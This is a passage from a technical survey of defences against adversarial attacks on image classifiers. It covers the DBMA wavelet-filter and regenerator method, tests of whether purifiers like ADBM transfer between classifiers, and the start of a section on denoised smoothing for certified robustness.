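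Some stealing methods use no proxy images. They train a generator to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, and then train the copy on those. The defender then doesn't need to collect pictures, but doing so may still help. In the experiments in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black Box Attack* (2022), an ordinary GAN that only imitated a proxy dataset could produce a more effective surrogate for attacks than DaST, which uses no proxy images. The proposed explanation is that when a method searches through all possible images, most of the training is wasted on useless ones.

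Nayak and colleagues do not report how accurate their surrogate was or how many synthetic images they used, so their results do not show how closely a surrogate must match the victim classifier for the method to work. If the match is poor, the perturbations computed on the surrogate may be unlike those that fool the victim, and the regenerator is more likely to learn quirks that only the surrogate has.

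### Perturbed copies from the surrogate

In the second step, the defender runs a gradient attack on S to produce a perturbed copy x′ of each synthetic image x. These are transfer attacks on F, so some of them will not fool it. This matters little for training R, since the loss compares responses of S, which the perturbations do fool. It matters more for setting the filter, because the defender does that by checking how F labels the perturbed images. If the perturbations seldom fool F, filtering will appear almost unnecessary.

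### A filter that keeps the strongest details

A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and a set of details, which record how neighbouring pixels differ. The simplest kind, the Haar transform, works on blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block with 100 and 104 in the top row and 98 and 102 below. Four sums, each halved, describe it completely:

- coarse value: (100 + 104 + 98 + 102) / 2 = 202
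- left minus right: (100 − 104 + 98 − 102) / 2 = −4
- top minus bottom: (100 + 104 − 98 − 102) / 2 = 2
- diagonal difference: (100 − 104 − 98 + 102) / 2 = 0

Applying the same sums to the four coefficients gives back the original pixels. Suppose the filter keeps only the coarse value and the largest detail, −4, and sets the rest to zero. Both rows of the reconstructed block are then 99 and 103. The filter has kept the difference between left and right but removed the fainter one between top and bottom.

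Now suppose an attacker shifts each pixel by one step in a diagonal pattern, making the block 101, 103, 97, 103. The diagonal coefficient becomes 2, the filter deletes it, and the output is again 99, 103, 99, 103. A perturbation of the same size along the existing edge makes the block 99, 105, 97, 103 and changes the largest detail coefficient from −4 to −6. The filter keeps that coefficient and returns 98, 104, 98, 104, so the whole perturbation remains.

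This block is a made-up example. Nayak and colleagues use Daubechies wavelets, which use more pixels at a time, and apply the transform to the image and then again to the resulting coarse values. They rank the details by size over the whole image and keep the largest k%. For one colour channel of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, two rounds give about 64 coarse values and 960 details, so at k = 16 the filter keeps all the coarse values and about 154 of the details.

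They keep the largest details because, in their measurements, the coarse values were much larger than the details and attacks changed them least in proportion. They inferred that large details should also be more reliable than small ones. The test results support this. With the filter alone in front of the victim, keeping the largest details gave 77.92% clean accuracy, keeping the same share at random gave 42.58%, and keeping the smallest gave 31.25%, practically the same as the 31.19% with no details at all. Accuracy under attack followed the same order.

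### Two rules for choosing how much to keep

The defender has no labelled images on which to tune k. DBMA instead checks whether the victim's label for a synthetic image stays the same after filtering. Write W_k for the filter. For N synthetic images, the two label consistency rates are

LCR_C(k) = share of images for which F(W_k(x)) has the same label as F(x)

LCR_A(k) = share of images for which F(W_k(x′)) has the same label as F(x)

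LCR_C is measured on clean images and LCR_A on perturbed ones. As k grows, LCR_C keeps rising because the filtered image gets closer to the original. LCR_A rises at first, because the victim classifier needs some detail to recognise anything, and then falls as the filter lets more of the perturbation through.

The text of the paper and the algorithm in its supplement turn these rates into a choice of k in different ways. According to the text, the defender adds the two rates and looks at how much the sum gains from each further percent of detail:

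LCR(k) = LCR_C(k) + LCR_A(k)

ROC(k) = LCR(k + 1) − LCR(k)

The chosen k is the point where ROC levels off close to zero. According to the algorithm, the defender counts only the perturbed images whose label changes, and picks the k with the fewest:

LFR(k) = 1 − LCR_A(k), and k̂ = argmin over k of LFR(k).

These rules can give different values of k. The rule in the text stops where the sum stops rising. LCR_A has already passed its peak by then, because it must be falling about as fast as LCR_C is rising. The algorithm stops at the peak of LCR_A, so it should remove more detail than the rule in the text, and it does not account for the effect on clean images. The published value for CIFAR-10, k = 16, follows the rule in the text.

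This choice matters less when a regenerator follows the filter. When the attacker's surrogate was a full AlexNet instead of a half-size one, the filter alone gave 27.73% accuracy under AutoAttack at k = 8 and 21.34% at k = 16. Adding the regenerator raised these figures to 41.08% and 40.56%, while clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher at k = 16. Nayak and colleagues say that k = 16 gives the best robust accuracy, which holds for the half-size surrogate but not quite for the full one. Someone reimplementing DBMA could follow either rule and lose little, provided the regenerator works.

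Choosing k also requires queries. The group tries every value up to 50, and the rule in the text requires two victim labels per image for each value, so ten thousand synthetic images would take about a million queries. The next step, training the regenerator, requires no queries.

### Why the regenerator needs three losses

The regenerator is a U-Net with five stages that shrink the image and five that enlarge it again. It takes a filtered image and returns a full one. Write x̄ = W_k(x) for the filtered clean image and x̄′ = W_k(x′) for the filtered perturbed one. Training combines three terms:

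L_cs = cos(S(R(x̄)), S(x))

L_kl = KL(soft S(R(x̄′)), soft S(R(x̄)))

L_sc = ‖R(x̄) − x‖₁ + ‖R(x̄′) − x‖₁

L = −λ₁ L_cs + λ₂ L_kl + λ₃ L_sc, with λ₁ = λ₂ = λ₃ = 1.

L_cs is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's scores for the rebuilt clean image and for the original. It equals 1 when the two sets of scores point in the same direction, and it has a minus sign in the total because training should increase it. L_kl measures how much the surrogate's class probabilities ("soft" turns scores into probabilities) differ between the rebuilt perturbed image and the rebuilt clean one, and is zero when they agree. L_sc is a pixel loss that compares both rebuilt images with the original. The surrogate's weights stay fixed during training, which runs for 300 passes through the synthetic images.

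The group trained one regenerator for each combination of losses and tested each on real CIFAR-10 images. The victim was an AlexNet, an early and fairly small convolutional network, and the defender's surrogate was a ResNet-18. The attacker used a half-size AlexNet and a budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages of images labelled correctly.

| Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
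| Filter only, no regenerator | 77.92 | 34.02 |
| Cosine | 78.96 | 33.81 |
| Pixel | 78.85 | 35.51 |
| KL | 9.82 | 8.98 |
| Cosine + pixel | 79.75 | 34.64 |
| Cosine + KL | 62.06 | 43.05 |
| KL + pixel | 65.94 | 46.14 |
| All three | 73.77 | 50.63 |

The collapse with KL alone occurs because L_kl compares the regenerator's outputs with each other, not with the original image. A regenerator that returned the same grey square for every input would minimise L_kl, but a classifier given only grey squares would be right about one time in ten, which matches the observed accuracy.

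The cosine and pixel losses prevent this because both use the original image as a reference. On their own, they hardly improve on the filter. The cosine loss involves only clean images, so it doesn't train the regenerator to treat a perturbation differently from any other detail. The pixel loss includes perturbed images, but it is susceptible to the error amplification that Liao and colleagues found.

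Every combination that raises accuracy under attack by more than two points contains the KL loss, and all of them lower clean accuracy. The formula suggests that this is because the regenerator can reduce L_kl in an unintended way. It is meant to make the perturbed image look more like the clean one to the surrogate, but it can also make the rebuilt clean image vaguer, so that the two are easier to match. The cosine loss does little to prevent this because it compares only the direction of the scores. If all the scores shrink towards zero, the cosine stays the same and the probabilities become more alike. That may be why cosine and KL together gave only 62.06% clean accuracy, and why adding the pixel loss, which keeps the image itself close to the original, recovered almost 12 points. Nayak and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also gave all three losses equal weight, so a defender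 who values clean accuracy more could try a smaller λ₂.

### What the filter and the regenerator each contribute

Finally, the defender puts the two components in front of the victim, so the defended pipeline returns F(R(W_k(x))). In the tests, the attacker steals this whole pipeline with the same method the defender used on the victim, and computes the perturbations on the stolen copy.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results against the half-size AlexNet for different amounts of detail. The bottom row uses no filter, so it compares the undefended victim with the regenerator alone.

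| Details kept | Clean, no regenerator | AutoAttack, no regenerator | Clean, with regenerator | AutoAttack, with regenerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.75 | 21.41 | 56.08 | 37.04 |
| 4% | 59.14 | 29.43 | 65.82 | 46.94 |
| 8% | 69.89 | 33.04 | 70.37 | 49.88 |
| 16% | 77.92 | 34.02 | 73.77 | 50.63 |
| 50% | 82.58 | 17.34 | 75.19 | 40.11 |
| All | 82.58 | 11.65 | 77.03 | 37.16 |

The full defence raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.65% to 50.63% and lowers clean accuracy from 82.58% to 73.77%. Neither component alone brings accuracy under AutoAttack close to 50%.

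Nayak and colleagues describe the regenerator as restoring the detail that the filter removed. The results at low k support this description. When the filter keeps only 1% of the details, the regenerator raises clean accuracy by 13 points. It cannot restore everything, and the victim model still labels only 56.08% of the regenerated images correctly, compared with 82.58% of the originals. A defender who filters too hard will immediately notice the large drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

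At k = 16 the regenerator lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points but raises accuracy under attack by more than 16. Even without a filter, when there is nothing to restore, it more than triples the undefended victim's accuracy under attack. So most of its value at the recommended setting comes from suppressing perturbations, or perhaps from adding helpful ones, as the regenerator of Liao and colleagues did.

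The type of filter also matters. Nayak and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier filter, which removes all detail finer than a certain frequency wherever it occurs. The regenerator reached 35.47% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 37.16% it reached with no filter. The Fourier filter blurs an animal's outline as much as the speckle in the background, while the wavelet filter can keep the outline and remove the speckle. Two other wavelet families did as well as Daubechies, so the benefit seems to come from selecting the strongest details and not from the particular wavelet.

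The second test used SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a budget of 4/255 and k = 20. Clean accuracy fell from 94.49% to 90.91%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.79% to 71.71%, compared with 58.47% for the filter alone. The gain was smaller than on CIFAR-10, but the two are hard to compare because the attack on SVHN was half as strong and the undefended victim was far more accurate under attack.

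The group also compared DBMA with two defences that distort each image at random and need no training data. RDG drops and shifts pixels, and SIT applies random transformations. On CIFAR-10, both had an accuracy of a little over 29% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy of 67.58% for RDG and 51.16% for SIT. The wavelet filter alone did better than either, but against the full-size AlexNet attacker it did slightly worse than both. The complete pipeline still did much better than both against that attacker, so the advantage over random distortion depends on the regenerator.

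### How far to trust the 50% figure

AutoAttack was the weakest of the three attacks the group tried, and it also did less damage than projected gradient descent in Chen and Lu's tests on small images. The full defence scored 42.71% under both the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, about 8 points lower than under AutoAttack. The regenerator is not the cause of this gap, because the undefended victim also scored higher under AutoAttack (11.65%) than under projected gradient descent (4.53%). AutoAttack is good at fooling the model it runs on, here the attacker's surrogate, but a perturbation that only just fools the surrogate may fail on the victim. The 42.71% figure is therefore a better summary of the protection.

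It is also uncertain why the score improves, because the attacker steals F for the undefended score and the whole pipeline for the defended one, so the surrogates and perturbations differ. Part of the improvement may come from the regenerator removing perturbations, and part may come from the pipeline being harder to copy, which leaves the attacker with a worse surrogate. Both would help the defender, but the second would disappear if the attacker found a better way to steal. Two results would help to separate these effects: the accuracy of the attacker's surrogates, and the pipeline's accuracy on perturbations made for the undefended victim. Nayak and colleagues report neither. They did vary the surrogates and the stealing method and also tried a larger victim, a ResNet-34, and the defence helped each time, though by very different amounts.

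### Locating a fault with queries alone

If such a pipeline performs badly, the defender needs to know which step to repeat. The defender has no correct labels but can compare labels with one another. Each check below needs only queries to the victim and the defender's own networks. W is the filter at the chosen k.

| Labels to compare | Images to use | What frequent disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
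| S(x) and F(x) | Proxy images kept out of the stealing step | The surrogate is a poor copy |
| F(W(x)) and F(x) | Real traffic | The filter removes too much detail |
| F(R(W(x))) and F(x) | Real traffic, after the same check on synthetic images went well | The synthetic images are unlike the traffic |
| F(R(W(x′))) and S(R(W(x′))) | Perturbed synthetic images | The regenerator has fitted the surrogate and not the victim |

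The second check is to recompute LCR_C on real images. DBMA computes it on synthetic ones, and if those are smoother than the photographs customers send, the chosen k may be too low for the real task.

The published accuracies allow a rough version of the same diagnosis for clean images. On SVHN, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.28 points and the regenerator by another 3.30. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered it by 4.66 points and the regenerator by another 4.15. Keeping more detail on CIFAR-10, at k = 50, eliminates the filter's share of the drop, but the full pipeline's clean accuracy still falls by more than 7 points. Most of that drop must come from the regenerator, so a defender who wants higher clean accuracy would do better to adjust the regenerator's loss functions or find more realistic training images.

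## Testing whether a regenerator protects classifiers it was not trained with

DBMA trains its regenerator against a copy of the victim and then places it in front of the original, so the method works only if the protection transfers between classifiers. A defender with a closed victim can measure the final accuracy but not how much protection was lost in the transfer, because that would require a second regenerator trained on the victim itself. Researchers can make this comparison with open classifiers. Their results are mostly encouraging, but several of the tests change something other than the classifier, either instead of it or along with it.

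### What to measure

Suppose that a regenerator has trained with a guide model H, and the tester wants to know whether it protects a new victim F. The tester freezes the regenerator, so that nothing in it can adapt to F. Then the tester trains a second regenerator with F as the guide and everything else unchanged. Call this one native. Three accuracies of F on attacked images give the share of protection that the frozen regenerator retains:

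share retained = (transferred − undefended) / (native − undefended)

A share of 1 means that F gains as much from the frozen regenerator as from its own. A share of 0 means that it gains nothing, and a negative share means that the frozen regenerator does harm.

Measuring transfer without the undefended accuracy would make it look better than it is. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measure how well a defence carries over to a new attack by the ratio of the two accuracies. When the classifier changes instead of the attack, such a ratio can be high even if the regenerator does nothing. In one of the tests below, an undefended ResNet scores 63.3% and its native regenerator raises this to 76.1%. A regenerator that returned every image unchanged would reach 83% of the native accuracy, but its retained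 share would be zero.

F also has to be new to the regenerator, both as a guide and as a source of perturbed training images. If F or a closely related model supplied those images, the regenerator has already been trained on perturbations that fool F, whichever model was the guide. If F is new in both roles, the tester can compute the test perturbations on F itself, which makes the attack strong and its source unfamiliar. Perturbations computed on a third model are usually weaker and leave a smaller gap between the undefended and native accuracies. If that gap is only a few points, sampling error can change the share a great deal.

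A fourth measurement, F's accuracy with an unguided regenerator, is a useful control because such a regenerator may protect F too. Against the Inception-v4 attack at 16/255 in Liao and colleagues' main experiment, the pixel-loss regenerator achieved nearly half the gain of the logit-guided one. A stricter version of the share replaces the undefended accuracy with this fourth measurement. It excludes the benefit of having any regenerator, and so measures whether the benefit of training with a particular classifier carries over.

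### An Inception-guided regenerator in front of a ResNet

Liao and colleagues made the three basic measurements. They placed the logit-guided regenerator trained with Inception-v3 in front of a ResNet and compared it with a regenerator guided by the ResNet. The table below lists their accuracies as percentages of test images, and the last column gives the result of applying the formula to them.

| Source of the perturbations | Budget | Undefended | Inception-guided | ResNet-guided | Share retained |
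|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, alone or in a group | 4/255 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 98% |
| Inception-v3, alone or in a group | 16/255 | 38.4 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 97% |
| Inception-v4 | 4/255 | 67.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 95% |
| Inception-v4 | 16/255 | 48.6 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 93% |

In the second row, the Inception-guided regenerator added 33.3 points for the ResNet, about 97% of the 34.5 points added by the native regenerator. The share is a little lower for Inception-v4, which was not used to make training images.

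The choice of guide made a clearer difference on clean images. Without a defence, the ResNet labelled 78.5% of them correctly. Its native regenerator lowered that by 0.1 percentage points, and the Inception-guided one lowered it by 1.1. The larger drop is still small, but it suggests that some of what the regenerator learned suits Inception-v3 better than other classifiers.

The 97% comes from a fairly easy test. Five of the seven attacks that supplied training images used a ResNet-50 v2, either alone or in the group, so the regenerator had trained on perturbations made for a close relative of the classifier it was now protecting. Training with Inception-v3 as the guide would have rewarded removing these perturbations only to the extent that they affected Inception-v3. But perturbations partly transfer between models, so the regenerator probably learned something about them. The test attacks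 were also oblivious and fairly mild for a ResNet. Liao and colleagues did not report results for the pixel-loss regenerator in front of the ResNet, so the stricter share is unknown.

The case for transfer would be much stronger if the share stayed near 97% when the training attacks included no ResNet and the test perturbations were computed on the victim classifier.

### ADBM and an attacker who knows the defence

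Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, tested transfer against a much stronger attacker. Their regenerator, the adversarial diffusion bridge model, addresses a weakness in DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model trained only on noisy versions of clean images to process noisy versions of attacked ones. ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model on attacked images so that denoising ends at the clean image.

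During fine-tuning, the program mixes a perturbation δ into the noisy image along with the Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n + cₜ · δ

cₜ = ᾱ₊ (1 − ᾱₜ) / (√ᾱₜ (1 − ᾱ₊))

Here ᾱ₊ is the value of ᾱₜ at the noise level where purification starts. At that level cₜ equals √ᾱ₊, the same factor that multiplies the image, so the whole perturbation is present. As the noise level falls to zero, so does cₜ. The network has to estimate the noise and the remaining perturbation together:

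L_ADBM = ‖n + (cₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · δ − n_θ(xₜ, t)‖₂²

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary diffusion loss, so the defender can start from an existing model. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

The loss does not include a classifier, but the program uses one to find δ. It denoises the image, passes the result to the classifier, and takes three gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss. The classifier is therefore an attack-source model, not a guide. Using it accounts for most of ADBM's improvement over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's average accuracy under attack was 49.1%. ADBM's was 50.1% when δ came from raising the diffusion model's own loss, and 53.5% when it came from raising the loss of a classifier, the large convolutional network WideResNet-70-16.

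Li and colleagues then placed the model fine-tuned with WideResNet-70-16 in front of the smaller WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer, without training it further. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an ADBM specifically for each of these two classifiers.

The attacker knew the whole defended pipeline and ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent through both networks. The regenerator adds random noise, so its gradient changes between runs, and the attacker averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step. Li and colleagues attacked 512 test images under three separate limits: 8/255 on the change to each pixel value (l∞), 12 on the sum of absolute changes (l1), and 1 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation (l2), with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. ADBM had been trained only on attacks under the l∞ limit.

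| Victim | Regenerator | l∞ | l1 | l2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure | 42.4 | 60.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ADBM, transferred | 45.1 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ADBM, native | 45.3 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| Vision transformer | DiffPure | 25.0 | 41.8 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Vision transformer | ADBM, transferred | 28.9 | 46.7 | 54.1 | 43.2 |
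| Vision transformer | ADBM, native | 30.9 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 45.1 |

(The l1 and l2 figures for WideResNet-28-10 look swapped, since l2 accuracy is the higher of the two for these methods in the paper's other CIFAR-10 results. The averages would be the same.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the transferred model is about as robust as the native ones. How well the figures support this depends on the undefended accuracy of these two victims, which they do not report. The undefended WideResNet-70-16 scored zero under all three limits. If the new victims also score about zero, the transferred model retains over 99% of the native model's accuracy gain for WideResNet-28-10 and 96% for the transformer.

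Most of that protection comes from the original diffusion model, though, which needs no classifier, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Measured as a gain over DiffPure, the transferred model keeps about 95% of the native model's improvement on WideResNet-28-10 and 66% on the transformer. A third of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore seems to be lost when the regenerator moves from a convolutional network to a transformer. The evidence for this is weak, because the transferred and native models differ by only 1.9 points on the transformer, and repeated runs of the main experiment varied by about 2 points. The native model leads under all three limits, but the three tests are not independent if they used the same 512 images.

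Some victims are harder to protect than others. In DiffPure's results, WideResNet-28-10 scored 42.4% and the transformer 25.0% with the same diffusion model and the same l∞ limit. Neither classifier was used to train DiffPure, so its training did not favour either one. The retained share does not show this difference because it compares each victim only with itself.

The choice of attack matters just as much. When Li and colleagues attacked the undefended WideResNet-70-16 and passed the images through each regenerator, DiffPure scored 90.16% and ADBM 90.39%. Fine-tuning added only 0.23 points under this oblivious attack, compared with 5.5 points under the l∞ attack on the full pipeline. A transfer test with the oblivious attack would have given ADBM a share close to 1 on any victim where DiffPure also does well. Oblivious attacks can be informative, and one exposed the failure of Liao's pixel-loss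 regenerator, but we can learn little from a high share if an unguided regenerator scores just as well.

### Success on several classifiers without a swap

A defence can do well on many classifiers without any transfer between them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, report good results on WideResNets and ResNets, but the classifier takes part in training. Their regenerator first damages the image by adding random noise and masking small patches, which also damages the perturbation. A generative network then fills in the picture. They fine-tune this network with

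L = L_gen + λ · J(F(R(x′)), y), with λ = 0.1,

where L_gen is the network's original loss and J the classification loss. The second term is Liao's class-label loss, with the victim as its own guide.

With a GAN as the generative network, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 59.57% to 72.85% under AutoAttack at 8/255. After fine-tuning, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 76.37% and a ResNet-50 71.2% under the same type of attack. The training procedure therefore works for several classifiers. Lin and colleagues don't report testing a regenerator tuned for one classifier with another, so these results don't establish whether a single regenerator can protect several.

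They do supply two of the three numbers needed to calculate the stricter share. On the WideResNet-28-10, a regenerator tuned for some other classifier would have to score about 66% to retain half the benefit of fine-tuning. Because the loss rewards any change to the image that helps F, such a regenerator could also score below the untuned 59.57%. Lin and colleagues observe that their tuned network adds information to the image that improves classification. Another classifier might not benefit from that information.

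Transfer matters less in practice if the regenerator can be retrained quickly. The paper estimates that generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning takes 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model. A defender who owns an open victim and uses the GAN could therefore retrain whenever the victim changes. Retraining on a closed victim is impossible because the loss requires F's gradient.

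Zhang and colleagues address transfer between classifiers directly. One of their research questions is whether a defence trained on images that attack one classifier also works on images that attack another. Their regenerator is a U-Net with extra residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added back to their output). It trains together with a critic, as in a GAN, on

L = L_GAN + 100 · ‖R(x′) − x‖₁ + Σₖ aₖ ‖Vₖ(R(x′)) − Vₖ(x)‖₁,

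where Vₖ is the output of layer k of VGG19, a public image network, and aₖ averages the differences within that layer. VGG19 is the guide, but it is not among the ImageNet victims, which are Inception-v3, ResNet50V2 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The regenerator therefore never learns from the scores of a classifier it has to protect, much like the one by Naseer and colleagues, which also used a VGG network.

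Zhang and colleagues report that the defence transfers well between target classifiers and restores accuracy from near zero to an average of 72%. With the regenerator, the three target classifiers scored 76.1%, 62.4% and 76.5% on clean images. The attacks target the classifiers themselves, so these results are comparable to Liao's rather than to those from ADBM's harder test.

### Changing the images and keeping the classifier

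Chen and Lu seem at first to contradict all this. They argue that a diffusion purifier tends to undo changes that the classifier has learned to ignore. They write an unfamiliar but harmless image as A·x + n, where A is a change such as a new colour scheme and n is random noise. Denoising pulls this image towards the diffusion model's training data and can remove details that the classifier needed.

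For their recolouring test, they transferred the colours of each of 20 ImageNet test pictures to the rest of the test set, making 20 recoloured copies. The diffusion purifiers lost more accuracy than MAEP, their own feed-forward regenerator, on these copies and on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs.

In another experiment, they switched the regenerator's training dataset from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 or the reverse. The victim was always a WideResNet-28-10 trained on the test dataset, and the attack was AutoAttack at 8/255, computed without taking the regenerator into account. Without a defence, the victims' accuracy on clean images was 94.78% for CIFAR-10 and 81.66% for CIFAR-100, and both fell to zero under attack. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

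| Test dataset | Regenerator | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.58 / 89.45 | 94.50 / 69.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISCO | 89.26 / 85.33 | 89.78 / 87.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAEP | 92.30 / 88.73 | 91.58 / 84.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 61.98 / 61.19 | 81.00 / 40.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISCO | 69.78 / 76.91 | 72.50 / 69.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAEP | 73.67 / 76.22 | 75.37 / 68.75 |

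Because the undefended accuracy under attack is zero, the retained share is the ratio of the two accuracies under attack. DiffPure retains 77% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. The two feed-forward regenerators retain at least 90% in every case, and DISCO even does slightly better on CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-100.

DiffPure's clean accuracy does not fit Chen and Lu's explanation that a diffusion model trained on the wrong dataset pulls images towards that dataset. This should lower clean accuracy, but clean accuracy rose to within a point of the undefended victim's. A purifier that added too little noise would leave the image almost unchanged, giving high clean accuracy but weak protection, so the runs may have used different noise settings. All four of DiffPure's figures in the last column are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test on only 200 images. The 20-point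 drop is too large to be sampling error even in a test that small, but its cause remains unclear.

When trained on CIFAR-100, DISCO and MAEP gave higher accuracy on attacked images from that dataset than on clean ones. Chen and Lu suggest that a regenerator trained only on attacked images subtracts a similar pattern from every image, including clean images, which have no perturbation to remove. To estimate how much this lowers accuracy, they subtracted attack perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 classified 89.94% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 95.16% in the ideal case where the regenerator restores the clean image.

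Chen and Lu write that DISCO (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) balances clean and robust accuracy well across different classifiers, attacks and datasets, although it trains on the pixel loss alone. They also tested DISCO and MAEP, both trained on CIFAR-10, as defences for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the images, their resolution and the victim's architecture all changed at once. Under an oblivious AutoAttack at 4/255, DISCO scored only 1.3 points lower than when trained on ImageNet, and MAEP 3.3 points lower. The combined change evidently did little harm against this attack.

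Liao and colleagues and Li and colleagues test a regenerator on the same images with a different classifier, while Chen and Lu mostly keep the classifier and change the images. A regenerator can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Chen and Lu's argument also implies that, on recoloured images, a diffusion purifier should reduce accuracy more for a classifier trained to ignore colour than for one that was never good at such images. Comparing two classifiers of the same architecture, one trained with recolouring and one without, would be enough to test this.

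The next table sorts the studies by what was new to the regenerator at test time.

| Study | New at test time | Already present in training |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, Inception-v3 attacks | Victim (it was not the guide) | The test attacks' source models, including a ResNet |
| Liao and colleagues, Inception-v4 attacks | Victim and attack-source model | A ResNet, as an attack-source model |
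| Li and colleagues | Victim and attack-source model; l1 and l2 limits | CIFAR-10 images and the l∞ limit |
| Lin and colleagues | Some types of attack | The victim, as guide |
| Zhang and colleagues, question on classifiers | Victim and attack-source model | The type of attack |
| Naseer and colleagues | Victim and attack-source models | Everyday photographs |
| Nayak and colleagues (DBMA) | Victim's own gradients and images | A copy trained to imitate the victim |
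| Chen and Lu, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Images and classes | Similar small pictures |
| Chen and Lu, CIFAR-10 to ImageNet | Images, resolution and victim's architecture | Nothing specific to ImageNet |

### Shared weaknesses or recovered images

Li and colleagues guess that ADBM transfers because adversarial perturbations also transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers are vulnerable to changes in the same directions, a regenerator that learns to cancel those changes for one will also protect the other. Helpful perturbations that it adds for one classifier could also help the other.

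The other explanation is that the regenerator recovers the clean image, which any good classifier can then label. ADBM's training loss is designed to achieve this recovery. Li and colleagues prove that, with a single denoising step, the expected squared distance between the rebuilt image and the clean one is at most a constant times the training loss, so a loss of zero would mean perfect recovery.

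A regenerator that recovers clean images should protect any classifier that handles the same kind of image. If it only cancels weaknesses that classifiers share, it protects those that resemble the model it was trained with, and a defender who can't inspect their classifier may not know whether it does.

Exact recovery cannot be the whole explanation. The logit-guided regenerator produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked ones, yet the ResNet still kept about 97% of the protection. Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are even harder to explain by recovery. The classifier scored 89.6% on clean images, but 94.6% on images rebuilt after an FGSM attack and above 91% on images rebuilt after two stronger attacks. Perfect copies of the originals would have given 89.6%, so the regenerator must have made the images easier to classify than the originals. The perturbations may have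 revealed the correct labels, as those of FGSM can.

Chen and Lu used the peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely rebuilt ImageNet pictures match the originals. DiffPure reached 25.5 decibels and MAEP reached 34.8, or typical errors of about 14/255 and 5/255 per pixel value. DiffPure's error is larger than the usual attack budget, yet it protects classifiers well against oblivious attacks. A regenerator could still restore the shapes and textures that most classifiers use, even if it gets the exact pixel values wrong.

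ADBM's results slightly favour the shared-weaknesses explanation. The benefit of fine-tuning carried over almost completely to another WideResNet and less completely to a transformer, as expected if transfer depends on similarity between classifiers. But this is weak evidence, since it comes from only two victim classifiers and a difference of 2 points.

The move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet suggests that the regenerator may have learned what gradient perturbations look like, because many of them are fine, noisy patterns that change a large share of pixel values by nearly the maximum allowed. A network trained on tiny pictures in ten classes has learned little about what a clean ImageNet photograph looks like. A regenerator that relied on recognising these perturbations would protect very different classifiers as long as attackers kept using them, but could fail when attackers changed method.

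A specially designed attack could separate these explanations. The tester would look for a perturbation that fools the new victim F but hardly affects the guide H:

maximise J(F(x′), y) − μ · ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖₁, subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A large μ keeps the guide's scores close to their original values, so the perturbation exploits weaknesses that the two classifiers do not share. ADBM has no guide, so H would be the classifier used to make its training perturbations. The tester would compare the large-μ attack with an ordinary attack on F that lowers its undefended accuracy by the same amount. If the regenerator recovers clean images, it should protect F about equally well against both attacks. If it relies on shared weaknesses, it should do much worse against the large-μ attack. If it has learned to recognise gradient perturbations by their appearance, the result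 should depend on how similar the two attacks' perturbations look, so the tester would also need an attack that produces smoother patterns.

A second check is to measure Liao and colleagues' layer-by-layer error inside the ResNet, since they measured it only inside Inception-v3, which was the guide. This would show whether the rebuilt images also produce responses close to those for clean images in a classifier not used in the loss. If the error was low in the guide but high in the ResNet, that would mean the regenerator had fitted to the guide, even if the ResNet still gave the right labels under a weak attack.

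## Certifying a closed classifier with a denoiser trained on surrogates

Every robust accuracy given so far depends on the attack the tester chose, and a better attack could lower it. A certified defence instead proves, for each image, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed that a regenerator can give an existing classifier this kind of guarantee, even if the defender can only query the classifier. They train the regenerator, which they call a denoiser, on surrogates, and a poor surrogate weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false.

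### A majority vote over noisy copies

The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. A defender cannot retrain a closed victim, so Salman and colleagues clean each copy with a regenerator R before the victim F sees it:

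G(x) = the label c that maximises P[F(R(x + n)) = c], where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

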